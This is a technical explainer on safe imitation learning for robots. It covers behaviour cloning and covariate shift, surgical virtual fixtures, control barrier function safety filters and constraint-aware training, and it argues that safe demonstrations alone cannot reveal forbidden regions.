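# Learning Safe Robot Policies from Demonstrations: Forbidden Regions and Why Safe Demonstrations Do Not Reveal Them

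## Robots that learn by copying, and the states they must not enter

Learning from demonstration, or imitation learning, is a family of methods for teaching a robot a task by showing it how. A person, or a computer program that can already do the task, steers the robot through it several times, and a learning algorithm turns the recordings into a rule that the robot then follows on its own. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) explains that these methods are usually used because a demonstration is often easier to produce than a program or a mathematical description of the goal, and can be safer than letting the robot experiment.

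A careful teacher keeps the robot out of danger while recording, so the recordings contain only safe situations. When the robot works alone, it copies the teacher's behaviour slightly wrong, and these small errors can lead it into situations the teacher never entered, some of which are unsafe.

### A pushing task and its vocabulary

*Constraint Estimation and Derivative-Free Recovery for Robot Learning from Demonstrations* (Lee, Laskey and colleagues, 2018) uses a simulated tabletop task called Pusher. A one-armed robot with seven degrees of freedom has to push a light grey cylinder to a green goal, and neither the arm nor the cylinder may collide with two red regions. The cylinder's starting position varies, so the robot cannot succeed by replaying one recorded motion. The robot receives no information about the red regions, but the *supervisor* whose behaviour it copies (many papers say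 "expert") does. In Pusher the supervisor is itself a program, which the researchers trained by reinforcement learning, meaning trial and error guided by a numerical score.

The *state*, $x$, is the situation of the robot and its surroundings at one moment. In Pusher, it consists of the arm's joint angles and their velocities, and the positions of the cylinder, the goal and the tip of the arm. The *control*, $u$, is the command the robot issues in that state, which in Pusher is a change in the arm's pose. A *policy* is a rule that maps each state to a control; $\pi^*$ is the supervisor's policy and $\hat{\pi}$ is the one the robot learns. Running a policy for $T$ steps produces a *trajectory*, the sequence $\tau = (x_0, u_0, x_1, u_1, \ldots, x_T)$. A *demonstration* is a trajectory that the supervisor produced. Lee and colleagues collected 120 demonstrations for each trial.

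What a control leads to is a matter of physics, and usually of some chance. The distribution $p(x_{t+1} \mid x_t, u_t)$ gives the probability of each next state. The robot does not have this distribution, and for pushing, where friction and contact matter, even an engineer would struggle to write it down. The probability of a whole trajectory under a policy $\pi$ is a product over the steps:

$$p(\tau \mid \pi) = p_0(x_0)\prod_{t=0}^{T-1} p(u_t \mid x_t; \pi)\; p(x_{t+1} \mid x_t, u_t)$$

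The policy appears in this product at every step, so changing the policy changes which states the robot visits. Averaging over the time steps gives $p(x; \pi)$, which measures how often the robot visits state $x$ under policy $\pi$.

### The safe region, the forbidden region and the support

Let $\mathcal{X}$ be the set of all states. The *safe region* $K$ is the set of states that satisfy the constraints of the task, and the *forbidden region* $K^C$ is the set of all other states. Research groups use different terms for these regions. *Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2019), for instance, uses "safe set" and "unsafe set". In Pusher, $K^C$ contains every state in which the arm or the cylinder collides with a red region.

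A forbidden region can be defined by quantities other than position, such as force or tilt. In surgery, the constraint may be a limit on how hard the robot pulls on tissue, which is hard to state in terms of endoscope images. In *Enhancing Safety in Learning from Demonstration Algorithms via Control Barrier Function Shielding* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a robot arm handles a cup of coffee near a person. It must keep a minimum distance from the person's arm and must not tilt the cup past a maximum angle. Users may prefer different distances, and one may want a wide margin even where the expected harm is small. The method treats that user's margin as the right one, so $K$ can depend on who is teaching.

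The *support* of the supervisor is the set of states that the supervisor has a non-zero probability of visiting. If the supervisor never breaks a constraint, the three sets nest:

$$\{x : p(x; \pi^*) > 0\} \;\subseteq\; K \;\subseteq\; \mathcal{X}$$

On the Pusher table, the support is something like a set of corridors within $K$ that run from the cylinder's possible starting points to the goal, bending around the red regions where necessary. A far corner of the table may also be safe, and so belong to $K$, but still lie outside the support because the supervisor has no reason to push anything there.

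The nesting rests on the assumption of safe demonstration, which Lee and colleagues write as

$$p(x; \pi^*) = 0 \quad \text{for every } x \in K^C.$$

Since $p(x; \pi^*)$ is an average of nonnegative quantities, it is zero only if the supervisor avoids $x$ at every step. A supervisor who cuts across the corner of a red region, even for an instant, violates the assumption.

A person teaching a robot this way has to recognise danger and avoid it, but only while recording demonstrations. She does not have to describe the danger, which helps when it is hard to put into words, as with tension in tissue. The learning algorithm can then treat every recorded state as safe, and Yang and colleagues construct their set of safe states this way, from all the states in the demonstrations. They also argue against collecting unsafe demonstrations, because a teacher should not be asked to risk injury to provide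 them.

The risk of injury cannot fully explain why training data leaves out unsafe behavior, though. *LIBERO-Safety* (2026) is a benchmark for vision-language-action models, which are large policies that map camera images and a written instruction to robot controls. It runs entirely in simulation, where a crash hurts no one. Its training corpus still contains only safe demonstrations, which the paper lists as a limitation.

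Whether it is realistic to assume that every demonstration is safe depends on the supervisor. A pipeline that generates collision-free demonstrations in simulation can test each one for collisions. A person guiding a real arm will sometimes slip, and *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes expert demonstrations as often imperfect. If one recording in a hundred briefly enters a forbidden region, the algorithm labels the states it visited there as safe. Most of the theory in this field assumes that this doesn't happen. Even under that assumption, we can infer only that the states the supervisor visits are safe, and any other state may be safe or unsafe.

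### Copying as a regression problem

The simplest way to learn from demonstrations is *behaviour cloning*. It uses recorded pairs of state and control to fit a function, now nearly always a neural network, that predicts the demonstrator's control from the state. This is ordinary supervised learning, like training a classifier on labelled photographs.

To see what it leaves out, start from what one would like to minimise. Let $\ell$ measure the difference between two controls, for example the Euclidean distance between them. The robot should agree with the supervisor in the situations that the robot itself gets into:

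$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p(\tau \mid \pi)} \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \ell\big(\pi(x_t), \pi^*(x_t)\big)$$

Behaviour cloning minimises something else:

$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p(\tau \mid \pi^*)} \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \ell\big(\pi(x_t), \pi^*(x_t)\big)$$

The two objectives differ only in the source of the trajectories, which is the robot's policy $\pi$ in the desired objective and the supervisor's policy $\pi^*$ in the cloning objective. In practice, cloning replaces the expectation with an average over the $N$ recorded demonstrations, and $\hat{\pi}$ is the policy with the lowest average loss.

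There are good reasons to train a policy on the supervisor's states instead of the robot's own. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) sets out both objectives and explains why error on the learner's own states is harder to optimise. When the dynamics are unknown, the only way to find out which states a policy visits is to run it. Changing the policy also changes the distribution of states on which it is evaluated, which makes the problem non-convex even if the loss is convex. One would also need the supervisor's action, $\pi^*(x)$, at states that only the robot has reached, and would have to run a partly trained policy near the forbidden regions. Cloning avoids these problems because it learns from recorded data, without running the robot.

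Neither objective includes $K$. If the loss on the robot's own trajectories were exactly zero, the robot would do what the supervisor does wherever it went, so it would be as safe as the supervisor. A small loss doesn't guarantee safety, because $\ell$ compares only the controls, not where they lead. A slightly wrong push adds the same loss in the middle of the table as it does a centimetre from a red region.

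### A small steering error

Pomerleau's *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, from around 1990, describes a van whose small neural network learned to steer in about five minutes by copying a human driver. The network took in a camera image reduced to 30 by 32 pixels and was trained to output the driver's current steering direction. Pomerleau saw that because the driver keeps to the centre of the road, the network gets no examples of how to steer back after the van has strayed.

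Suppose that the network imitates the driver very well, but its steering leaves the van pointing one degree to the left of the road's direction. At four miles an hour, the speed of Pomerleau's training drives, the van moves about three centimetres to the left each second, and after half a minute it is nearly a metre from the centre. The camera now shows the road from a position that the driver never took, so no training example covers that image. The network still produces a steering direction, but nothing in its training ensures that the direction is sensible. If it is wrong, the next image is even less like the training examples. *Stable-BC* (Mehta, Ciftci and colleagues, 2024) describes the same process in robot arms, where a wrong action in a new state takes the robot further from the training data and its actions become more wrong.

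This is called *covariate shift*, a mismatch between the distribution of states in the training data and the distribution the robot meets in use. In behaviour cloning, the robot's own errors cause the mismatch, and Ross and colleagues cite a result that the expected number of mistakes can grow with the square of the task's length.

Newer networks have not removed the problem. *Physical AI*, a survey by Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), reviews current variants of behaviour cloning, including policies that generate whole sequences of actions by diffusion. It finds that all of them train on demonstrated states and not on the states that the policy's own errors produce. Its example is a slightly misaligned grasp, after which the robot's camera images differ from those in the demonstrations. The survey also describes robomimic, a comparison of six learning algorithms on eight manipulation tasks,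 in which a low loss on held-out data did not ensure that the robot could do the task. We would expect this from the two objectives, because the held-out demonstrations also come from the supervisor.

Lee and colleagues measured the consequences on a physical da Vinci surgical robot, which had to follow a red line on a piece of gauze. The researchers counted a deviation of more than 4 millimetres as a collision. They gave over 50 demonstrations with the gauze at rest, using a controller that made no corrections, so the recorded trajectories never left the line. Then they mounted the gauze on a platform that moved at random while the learned policy ran. The plain cloned policy collided in 76% of its runs. This is a harsh test, because the forbidden region began only 4 millimetres from the demonstrated path and the platform kept pushing the robot off course. In the van example, the policy's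 own errors did that. The test does isolate the problem well, because the task constantly required corrections that the demonstrations didn't contain.

### What the robot lacks when it has drifted

A robot that leaves the support does not necessarily cause an accident. It may drift to a state in $K$ that the supervisor had no occasion to visit, where it may fail at its task and harm nothing, or it may drift into $K^C$. We cannot tell which from the recordings, because no state in them is labeled dangerous.

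One of Pomerleau's test drives shows that a network can learn to steer by a visible hazard without learning to avoid it. He trained the network on a poorly defined dirt road with a ditch along its right side. Because the road was hard to make out, the network learned to steer largely by the ditch's position. When the van drove the same road in the other direction, with the ditch on its left, it swerved from one side to the other. The training data paired images with steering directions, so they contained a correlation between the ditch and steering but no information that the van should stay out of the ditch.

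The robot also has no example of how to return, because the supervisor was never in the drifted state and so never showed which control to apply there. Pomerleau generated the missing examples with software. It shifted and rotated each camera image to create 14 more, as if the van were up to 1.25 metres to the side or pointed up to 6 degrees off course, and computed for each the steering that would bring the van back to where the driver was heading. This worked because the camera's height above the ground was known and the geometry of a road is simple. Real examples are harder to collect, since someone must first put the robot in a state it should have avoided. For cars, *ADAPS* (2019) calls collecting such data from physical accidents impractical, given the price of a vehicle and the danger to passengers and pedestrians.

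The robot also can't always undo its last move. On the Pusher table, the arm can push the cylinder but cannot pull it. If the cylinder has slid towards a red region, the arm has to move round to the far side and push it back from there. A supervisor who never let the cylinder slide has never had to make that movement.

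## Safe regions written down by people, from the 1990s to 2026

A person who knows where the danger is can describe it to the robot directly, in a form that a controller can check. Engineers were doing this for remotely operated robots by the early 1990s. They have since used several formats, which differ in what they can express and how strictly they constrain the robot.

### Virtual walls in surgery

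In teleoperation, a person moves a handle and a robot somewhere else repeats the movement. A *virtual fixture* is a restriction that software places on that movement. Rosenberg used the term in the title of a 1993 paper, which *Learning Geometry-Aware Virtual Fixtures From Sparse Demonstrations* (2026) cites. Some fixtures guide the hand along a path, as a ruler guides a pencil. A *forbidden-region* fixture keeps the tool out of part of the space, even if the person commands the robot to go there.

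The simplest forbidden region is everything behind a flat wall. Li, Gordon and colleagues (2020), in *Anatomical Mesh-Based Virtual Fixtures for Surgical Robots*, describe such a wall by a point $p$ on it and a vector $n$ of length one that points to the permitted side. If the tip of the tool is at $r$, its *signed distance* from the wall is

$$d = n^\top (r - p),$$

which is positive on the permitted side and negative behind the wall. The surgeon's hand commands a movement $\Delta r_{\text{des}}$, and the robot carries out the permitted movement closest to it:

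$$\min_{\Delta r}\; \|\Delta r - \Delta r_{\text{des}}\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad d + n^\top \Delta r \ge 0$$

Suppose the tip is 2 millimetres above the wall and the operator commands a move of 5 millimetres down and 3 sideways. The robot moves 2 millimetres down and 3 sideways. The fixture removes only the part of the command that would have crossed the wall.

Bone is curved, so Li and colleagues built their fixture from a three-dimensional mesh of a child's skull. Each triangle near the tool defines a wall, but the software can't enforce all these walls at once, because where the bone bulges towards the tool, each wall extends past its triangle and blocks free space beside the bulge. Their algorithm works out which walls apply at every control step, and it ran 180 times a second on a mesh of almost a million triangles. They tested it with a cutting tool on 3D-printed skulls. With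 the fixture on, the operator could trace a path while pressing down constantly, because the software stopped the cutter at the surface of the bone. Without it, the traces wandered, since depth is hard to judge through cameras. The tracing test had only five runs in each mode, but the fixture also improved path accuracy and depth control in the cutting experiments.

If a wall acts only on contact, a tool that arrives at speed has to stop almost instantly, which can cause peaks in acceleration, as Marinho, Adorno and colleagues (2018) point out in *Dynamic Active Constraints for Surgical Robots using Vector Field Inequalities*. They build on an older idea from path planning, the *velocity damper*, which slows the approach to an obstacle as the distance shrinks and leaves motion along its surface free. Their version covers moving obstacles and whole instruments. In surgery through the nose,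 the instruments are 10 to 30 centimetres long and the endoscope shows only the area around their tips, so the shafts can collide out of the surgeon's sight.

### Inequalities, average costs and rules over time

The wall is a special case of a general format, in which an engineer writes a function $c$ of the state and defines the safe region as

$$K = \{x : c(x) \le 0\}.$$

The constraint function is $c(x) = -d$ for the wall and $c(x) = R - \|r - o\|$ for a round obstacle of radius $R$ centred at $o$. Taking the maximum of several constraint functions combines them into one, because the maximum is at most zero only if all of them are. For the Pusher table, the maximum would be over every pair of a moving body and a red region.

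Cao and Borrelli (2026), in *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning*, combine two limits for a simulated racing car. The car violates the constraints if its lateral position is more than 0.55 metres from the centreline, or if its heading is more than 90 degrees off the direction of the track:

$$c(x) = \max\big(|y| - 0.55,\; |\psi| - \tfrac{\pi}{2}\big)$$

An inequality of this kind is a hard limit, because it has to hold at every step of every run. Reinforcement learning often uses a softer format, the *constrained Markov decision process*. This is a model of sequential decisions with a reward $R$ to maximise and a separate cost $C \ge 0$, whose average total must stay within a limit $\beta$:

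$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(x_t,u_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t C(x_t,u_t)\Big] \le \beta$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight. Suppose there is no discounting, each step spent touching a red region counts as 1, and the limit $\beta$ is 0.1. A robot that touches a region for one step in every tenth run meets the limit. So does a robot that touches one for ten steps in every hundredth run, because both average 0.1 steps of contact per run. The engineer may want to treat these robots alike when limiting wear on a gripper, but clearly not when limiting contact with a person.

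If $\beta$ is zero, the two formats agree, because an average of non-negative costs is zero only if the cost is zero with probability 1. But an algorithm has to estimate the average from a finite number of runs, and a hundred runs without a violation are still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true violation rate of about 3%.

Neither format says much about when a rule applies. A robot that carries a full cup should keep it upright, but the rule has no purpose while the cup stands on the table. *Signal temporal logic* is a language for rules about how measured quantities behave over time. Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeVLA-Bench*, use it to score simulated robots, and their rule for a held object is

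$$\mathbf{G}_{[0,T]}\big[\,\mathrm{tr}(t) \Rightarrow \theta(t) < 15^\circ\,\big].$$

The operator $\mathbf{G}_{[0,T]}$ means "at every time from 0 to $T$". The condition $\mathrm{tr}(t)$ is true while the robot is transporting the object, which here means that the gripper holds it more than 5 centimetres up. The angle $\theta(t)$ is the angle between the object's axis at time $t$ and its axis at the start.

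Such a formula also has a *robustness margin* $\rho$, which measures how far a run was from breaking the rule. For this rule it is the smallest gap during transport:

$$\rho = \min_{t:\,\mathrm{tr}(t)}\; \big(15^\circ - \theta(t)\big)$$

With a tilt limit of 15 degrees, the margin $\rho$ is 3 degrees if the cup's largest tilt while the robot carries it is 12 degrees. If the cup tilts to 18 degrees for a moment, $\rho$ is minus 3 degrees, even if the rest of the trip is steady. For a set of rules that must all hold, the margin is the smallest of the individual margins. The margin gives a learning algorithm a direction for improvement, which a verdict of safe or unsafe does not.

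A rule over time applies to a whole trajectory, while $K$ is a set of states. Checking the cup's tilt against its starting axis, for example, requires storing that axis. If the state is extended to include the past information the rule depends on, the rule can be written as a safe region.

### When braking is too late

All these formats describe violations. None of them marks the states from which a violation is merely certain to follow. Take a robot that drives straight at a wall at 2 m/s and can brake at 4 m/s². A body that brakes at rate $a$ from speed $v$ travels $v^2/(2a)$ before it stops, which in this case is

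$$\frac{(2\ \text{m/s})^2}{2 \times 4\ \text{m/s}^2} = 0.5\ \text{m}.$$

If the robot starts to brake 0.4 metres from the wall, it hits the wall at about 0.9 m/s. When it starts to brake, it is touching nothing, so its state is in $K$, but no control can prevent the collision.

The *backward reachable tube* is the set of states from which entry into the forbidden region can no longer be prevented, together with that region. If $d$ is the distance to the wall and $v$ the speed towards it, the tube for this robot is

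$$\{(d,v) : d < 0\} \;\cup\; \Big\{(d,v) : v > 0,\; d < \frac{v^2}{2a}\Big\}.$$

The tube depends on the robot as well as the wall. With worn brakes that slow it at only 2 m/s², the same robot needs a metre to stop. A delay of a tenth of a second between the camera and the brakes adds 20 centimetres.

What remains of $K$ outside the tube is the largest set in which the robot can stay for good. Cao and Borrelli call this the maximal control invariant set. If $f(x,u)$ is the next state, it is the largest set $K_\infty$ for which

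$$K_\infty = \{x \in K : f(x,u) \in K_\infty \text{ for some permitted } u\}.$$

In principle, a computer can find the tube by working backwards. It starts with the forbidden region, adds every state from which all controls lead into the set so far, and repeats this until nothing changes. In practice, there can be too many states. Yang and colleagues (2024) needed nine million grid points to cover the states of a point robot with two position and two velocity coordinates. A seven-jointed arm has fourteen position and velocity coordinates, not counting those of any objects on the table. A grid with a hundred values for each of the fourteen would have $10^{28}$ points.

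It takes less computation to check that the robot has at least one way to stay safe. The racing study simulates each candidate control followed by a fixed backup manoeuvre, in which the car brakes and steers to the centreline. The control passes if the car stays on the track for 15 simulated steps. The test rejects some controls that a better driver could have recovered from, and it is only as reliable as the simulation.

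### Control barrier functions and the smallest correction

A *control barrier function* is a function $h$ of the state that is non-negative on a safe set and limits how fast the robot may approach the set's edge. Checking only that $h$ is positive would be short-sighted, as Yang and colleagues note, because a fast vehicle can satisfy the check right up to the point where it can't stop. The condition therefore concerns the rate of change of $h$:

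$$\dot h \ge -\alpha h, \qquad \alpha > 0$$

To see why this keeps the robot safe, multiply $h$ by $e^{\alpha t}$ and differentiate:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\big(e^{\alpha t} h\big) = e^{\alpha t}\big(\dot h + \alpha h\big) \ge 0$$

The product $e^{\alpha t}h(t)$ never decreases, so $h(t) \ge h(0)\,e^{-\alpha t}$. If $h$ starts at or above zero, it never becomes negative. The general theory replaces $\alpha h$ with any strictly increasing function of $h$ that is zero at zero.

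Suppose a robot is 0.1 metres from a wall and the control $u$ is its speed towards the wall. Let $h$ be the gap, so that $\dot h = -u$. With $\alpha = 2$ per second, the condition becomes $-u \ge -2 \times 0.1$, so the robot may approach at no more than 0.2 m/s. At a gap of 0.05 metres, the limit falls to 0.1 m/s. If the robot always drives at the limit, the gap shrinks exponentially but never reaches zero. A larger $\alpha$ allows a faster approach but leaves less room for errors in the model.

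The same condition gives a *safety filter*, a component that checks each proposed control at run time and replaces it if necessary. Many robots have dynamics of the form $\dot x = F(x) + G(x)u$. The filter then takes the learned control $\hat\pi(x)$ and solves

$$\min_u\; \|u - \hat\pi(x)\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \nabla h(x)^\top\big(F(x) + G(x)u\big) \ge -\alpha h(x).$$

The constraint is linear in $u$, so a computer can solve the problem fast enough for a control loop. At 0.9 metres, the constraint reduces a learned command of 0.5 m/s to 0.2 m/s, but leaves a command of 0.1 m/s or any command to reverse unchanged. The method works like the surgeon's virtual wall, except that it constrains a learned policy instead of a hand and adds a velocity damper in front of the wall.

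The example was easy because the robot could change its speed at once. For the braking robot, the gap alone is a poor choice of $h$, since at 2 m/s and 0.4 metres the gap is positive but a crash is inevitable. A suitable function subtracts the braking distance:

$$h(d, v) = d - \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

The function $h$ is zero exactly at the edge of the backward reachable tube. If the robot brakes at rate $b$, then $\dot h = -v + vb/a$, which is zero at full braking, so some permitted control always meets the condition. At 1 metre from the wall and 2 m/s, $h$ is 0.5. With $\alpha = 2$, the filter requires braking of at least 2 m/s², half the robot's maximum.

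The filter has a weakness when the control comes from imitation. It accounts for the wall but not the task, so if the cloned policy keeps commanding the robot forwards, the filter will hold it just short of the wall indefinitely. Cao and Borrelli make the related point that frequent or large interventions can take the robot far from its intended behaviour. In the terms of the previous section, a filter can push the robot out of the supervisor's support.

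### A boundary drawn by the user

Someone still has to supply $h$, and few robot buyers could write one. SECURE, a method by Yang and colleagues, lets the user show the boundary by example. Besides safe demonstrations of the task, the user demonstrates *near-dangerous* states, which the robot would have to pass through before it could do harm. For example, a person might hold an arm at what feels like the closest acceptable distance from a stationary robot. A neural network then learns an $h$ that is positive on the safe states and negative on the near-dangerous ones. Later work tries to learn such barriers from safe demonstrations alone.

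At run time, SECURE draws a batch of controls from the learned policy and discards those that fail the barrier condition. It averages the rest, and if the average fails, it uses the safe sample closest to the average. If too few samples pass, it draws from a wider range. The method needs a model that predicts the next state for each control.

Yang and colleagues compared SECURE with behaviour cloning and with a method that infers a reward from the demonstrations and trains a policy on it. In a simulation where a car must reach a target among 16 others that move at random, the reward-based policy got into danger in 75.4% of runs and SECURE in 4.2%, with similar success rates. In a simulated pushing task with a top-heavy block, SECURE never toppled the block and succeeded in 96.6% of runs, against 52.9%. On a real arm that cut food near a person, both baselines hit the person's arm in all ten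 episodes and SECURE in none. These gaps are large, but the baselines had neither the near-dangerous states nor the model of the dynamics, so the results are better evidence that this extra information helps than that SECURE's learning algorithm is better.

Yang and colleagues report that SECURE still performed strongly with up to half of its safe and unsafe labels flipped. This robustness result is hard to interpret, because flipping half of the labels at random in a balanced set would leave no information in them.

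In the user study, twelve people taught a robot to serve coffee. Each guided the arm through the task five times. The robot then replayed the movement and paused at four points, where the participant showed safe and unsafe positions for their own arm and safe and unsafe tilts of the cup. This took less than an hour. In a second session, the participant fetched a book while the robot placed the coffee. The researchers varied whether the policy and the barrier came from that participant's data or from everyone's. Ratings were highest for a shared policy with a personal barrier, at 35.4 out of 42 for safety, but the differences between the four conditions were not statistically significant. Every condition used the shield, so the study could not test whether it made people feel safer.

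### Training on the constraint and removing the filter

Cao and Borrelli ask whether a known constraint can make the policy itself safer, so that it can run without a filter. The obvious way is to add a penalty for unsafe controls to the imitation loss. That has a flaw, which a single number is enough to show. Suppose the demonstrated control is 1.0 and the safe limit is 0.8. The policy minimises

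$$\tfrac12 (u - 1)^2 + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\max(0,\, u - 0.8)^2,$$

and the minimum is at $u = (1 + 0.8\lambda)/(1+\lambda)$. With $\lambda = 10$ this is about 0.82, still over the limit. The penalty has no slope at the limit itself, while the imitation loss is still pulling outwards, so no finite weight removes the excess completely. A very large weight makes training slow or unstable.

Their method, *interleaved projected gradient descent*, trains for the two aims in separate steps. One step moves the network's outputs towards the demonstrated controls. A block of safety steps follows. Before each safety step, a safety filter finds the safe control closest to each of the network's current outputs, and the step trains the network towards those controls. After training, the network drives without the filter.

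In the October 2026 racing study, a model-based controller is the supervisor and also labels states that the learner reaches. It is fast but unsafe, leaving the permitted region in about a quarter of its own episodes. All the learned policies in the table drove without a filter.

| Driver | Episodes with a violation | Mean lap time |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 31 of 120 (25.8%) | 5.171 s |
| Supervisor with run-time filter | 0 | 5.219 s |
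| Policy cloned from the supervisor | 55 of 360 (15.3%) | 5.144 s |
| Policy cloned from the filtered supervisor | 24 of 360 (6.7%) | 5.189 s |
| Imitation with a penalty, best weight | 21 of 360 (5.8%) | 5.136 s |
| Interleaved training | 7 of 720 (1.0%) | 5.139 s |

The fourth row matters most for learning from safe demonstrations. The filtered supervisor never violated the constraints, but the policy cloned from it violated them in 6.7% of episodes. Interleaved training reduced the rate to 1% without slowing the laps, and four of its six training runs ended with no violations.

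Cao and Borrelli also prove that, under certain conditions, the network's controls converge to the safe set on the training states. Those conditions do not hold in the race. The filter intervened on only about 7% of the states in the safety steps, and most of each correction affected states that needed none. The improvement came mostly through the training data, because the safety steps changed how the half-trained policy drove and therefore which states it reached and the supervisor labelled. A fresh network trained by plain cloning on data from one interleaved run violated the constraints in 13 of 360 episodes, compared with 110 for a network trained on data from an ordinary run. A written constraint can therefore help even after the filter is removed, but there is no guarantee for states outside the training data, and Cao and Borrelli still consider a run-time filter a sensible fallback.

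### Constraints that conflict or are hard to write

Two reasonable constraints may be impossible to satisfy together. In *Infeasible optimization problems and the hierarchical augmented Lagrangian method in imitation learning*, Andrews, Carpentier and Sathya (2026) simulate a car that has to stop for a pedestrian who suddenly appears at a distance $d$. The pedestrian constraint requires an acceleration of at most $-v^2/(2d)$, the braking formula from above. A second constraint caps the car's total acceleration. If the pedestrian appears too close to the car, stopping in time would exceed that cap.

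The supervisor in this simulation collided in 18% of runs. A policy trained with only the cap on braking collided in 31%, because it could not brake as hard as the supervisor. A policy trained with both constraints at equal priority compromised between them and collided in 14%. When Andrews and colleagues ranked avoiding the pedestrian above the cap and kept the violation of the cap as small as possible, the car never collided. This worked because the cap was a preference and the car could brake harder. If the cap had been the limit of the brakes, the car would have been inside the backward reachable tube, and no ranking of the constraints could have prevented a collision.

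Other constraints are hard to write. With camera images as the state, $c$ would have to be a function of pixels. Even for Pomerleau's van, with its 960 pixels, nobody could write an inequality that picks out the images taken from inside the ditch. Engineers usually have a perception system estimate a distance from the image, then write the constraint on that distance. The guarantee then depends on the accuracy of the estimate. If the robot is 10 centimetres from the wall but the estimated distance is 20, the filter with $\alpha = 2$ lets it approach at 0.4 m/s instead of 0.2. Some later methods avoid the formula by training on example images of failure.

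Soft tissue, such as a beating heart, raises a different difficulty because it changes shape. A skull keeps its shape between the scan and the operation, so Li and colleagues could use six markers to align their mesh. The method of Marinho and colleagues handles moving objects if the system can track or estimate their velocity, but tissue also stretches and tears under the tool. A mesh of the tissue's surface leaves out the tension inside it.

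Some rules depend on context. The 15-degree tilt rule makes sense for a full cup, but a robot has to tilt a wine bottle by about 60 degrees to slide it into a rack, and an empty bowl or a sealed carton can tilt freely. Fan and colleagues tag tasks and objects so that the tilt rule applies only where there is something to spill and the task doesn't require tilting. Because the tags cover whole episodes, a task that requires tilting at any point turns the rule off throughout, including any stretch where the robot carries the bottle across the room and should hold it upright.

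People would rather just say "don't spill the coffee", and they can add that sentence to the instruction for a vision-language-action model. But the sentence is then one more input to the policy, and no component checks whether the robot complies. Training may not teach the model to use the sentence either. If the cup was level in every demonstration, whether or not the instruction included the sentence, the model can fit the data perfectly without using it.

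To enforce the spoken sentence, someone has to turn it into a formula. For recent benchmarks, people do this by hand in formal languages, and Fan and colleagues describe two examples. VLA-Arena, from 2025, extends an existing language for defining robot tasks so that each definition can include its own safety constraints. SafeManip, from 2026, fills in templates for rules over time and compiles them into monitors that return "safe" or "unsafe". In both cases, a person has already made choices that the spoken sentence leaves open, including which objects count, which measurement stands for spilling, when the rule applies and where the threshold lies.

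A language model could make the same choices automatically, but it could make them badly. The tilt rule above is a plausible formula that misses the meaning of the words, because it measures tilt relative to the object's starting position. If the cup is already leaning by 20 degrees when the robot picks it up, the robot can hold it at that angle all the way to the table, spilling coffee, and still satisfy the rule with the full margin of 15 degrees.

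## Why safe demonstrations leave the forbidden region undetermined

Without further assumptions, no algorithm can infer the forbidden region from safe demonstrations, however many it has. Demonstrations on their own therefore cannot replace a constraint that nobody can write down, even though the supervisor who gave them knew where the danger was and kept away from it.

### The forbidden region is missing from the likelihood

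Suppose the supervisor records $N$ demonstrations, and let $D$ be the whole set. Applying the trajectory formula from the first section to each recording gives

$$p(D \mid \pi^*, K) = \prod_{i=1}^{N} p_0(x_0^i) \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} p(u_t^i \mid x_t^i; \pi^*)\; p(x_{t+1}^i \mid x_t^i, u_t^i).$$

The safe region $K$ appears on the left of this equation but not on the right. It influenced the recordings only through the policy $\pi^*$, which the supervisor chose with the danger in mind. Given the policy, the recordings would be just as probable if the red regions on the Pusher table were half their size or harmless.

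The assumption of safe demonstration does exclude some candidates. If $V$ is the set of visited states, any candidate for $K$ that leaves out part of $V$ is wrong. Every other candidate fits the recordings equally well:

$$V \subseteq K \subseteq \mathcal{X}$$

The smallest candidate is $V$, in which case only the visited states are safe. The largest is $\mathcal{X}$, in which case every state is safe.

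*Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations* (2020) counts a state as guaranteed safe only if every constraint consistent with the demonstrations marks it safe, and as guaranteed unsafe only if every such constraint marks it unsafe. Without other assumptions, only the visited states $V$ are guaranteed safe, because the demonstrations are consistent with a constraint that forbids every state outside $V$. No state is guaranteed unsafe, because the demonstrations are also consistent with a constraint that forbids nothing.

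To get further, we need a claim about what the supervisor would have done if a region had been safe. Let $R$ be an unvisited region, and let $q$ be the probability that the demonstrations would have missed $R$ even if it were safe. If $R$ is forbidden, they miss it for certain. Bayes' rule then updates the odds that $R$ is forbidden:

$$\text{odds after the demonstrations} = \frac{1}{q} \times \text{odds before}$$

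If the supervisor has no reason to go to $R$, then $q$ is 1 and the absence changes nothing. Suppose instead that $R$ lies across the quickest way to the goal, and that the supervisor would have crossed it in nine runs out of ten had it been safe. Five independent demonstrations would then all miss it with probability $0.1^5$, so the absence multiplies the odds that $R$ is forbidden by 100,000. The recordings are the same in both cases, so they cannot determine $q$. Any method that infers danger from absence has to get $q$ from another source, whether or not it states a value.

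### What an absent state can mean

On the Pusher table, a state may be missing from the recordings for several reasons:

- The state is forbidden, because the arm or the cylinder touches a red region in it.
- The state is safe but pointless for the task, such as one with the cylinder in a far corner.
- The robot cannot reach the state. A joint angle beyond the joint's mechanical stop is an example, and it makes no difference how anyone labels it until the robot gets a different arm.
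- The supervisor does visit the state, but rarely. Fifty demonstrations have a 95% chance of missing something that happens in one run in a thousand.
- The state breaks no constraint yet, but a violation is certain to follow.

The braking robot from the previous section shows the last case. A careful supervisor never records states in which the robot is too close to the wall to stop, and the learned robot should avoid them too. But these states lie in the backward reachable tube and outside $K^C$, and the recordings do not show where $K^C$ ends and the rest of the tube begins. A robot that had learned the tube as if it were the wall would stay farther from the wall than necessary once someone fitted better brakes.

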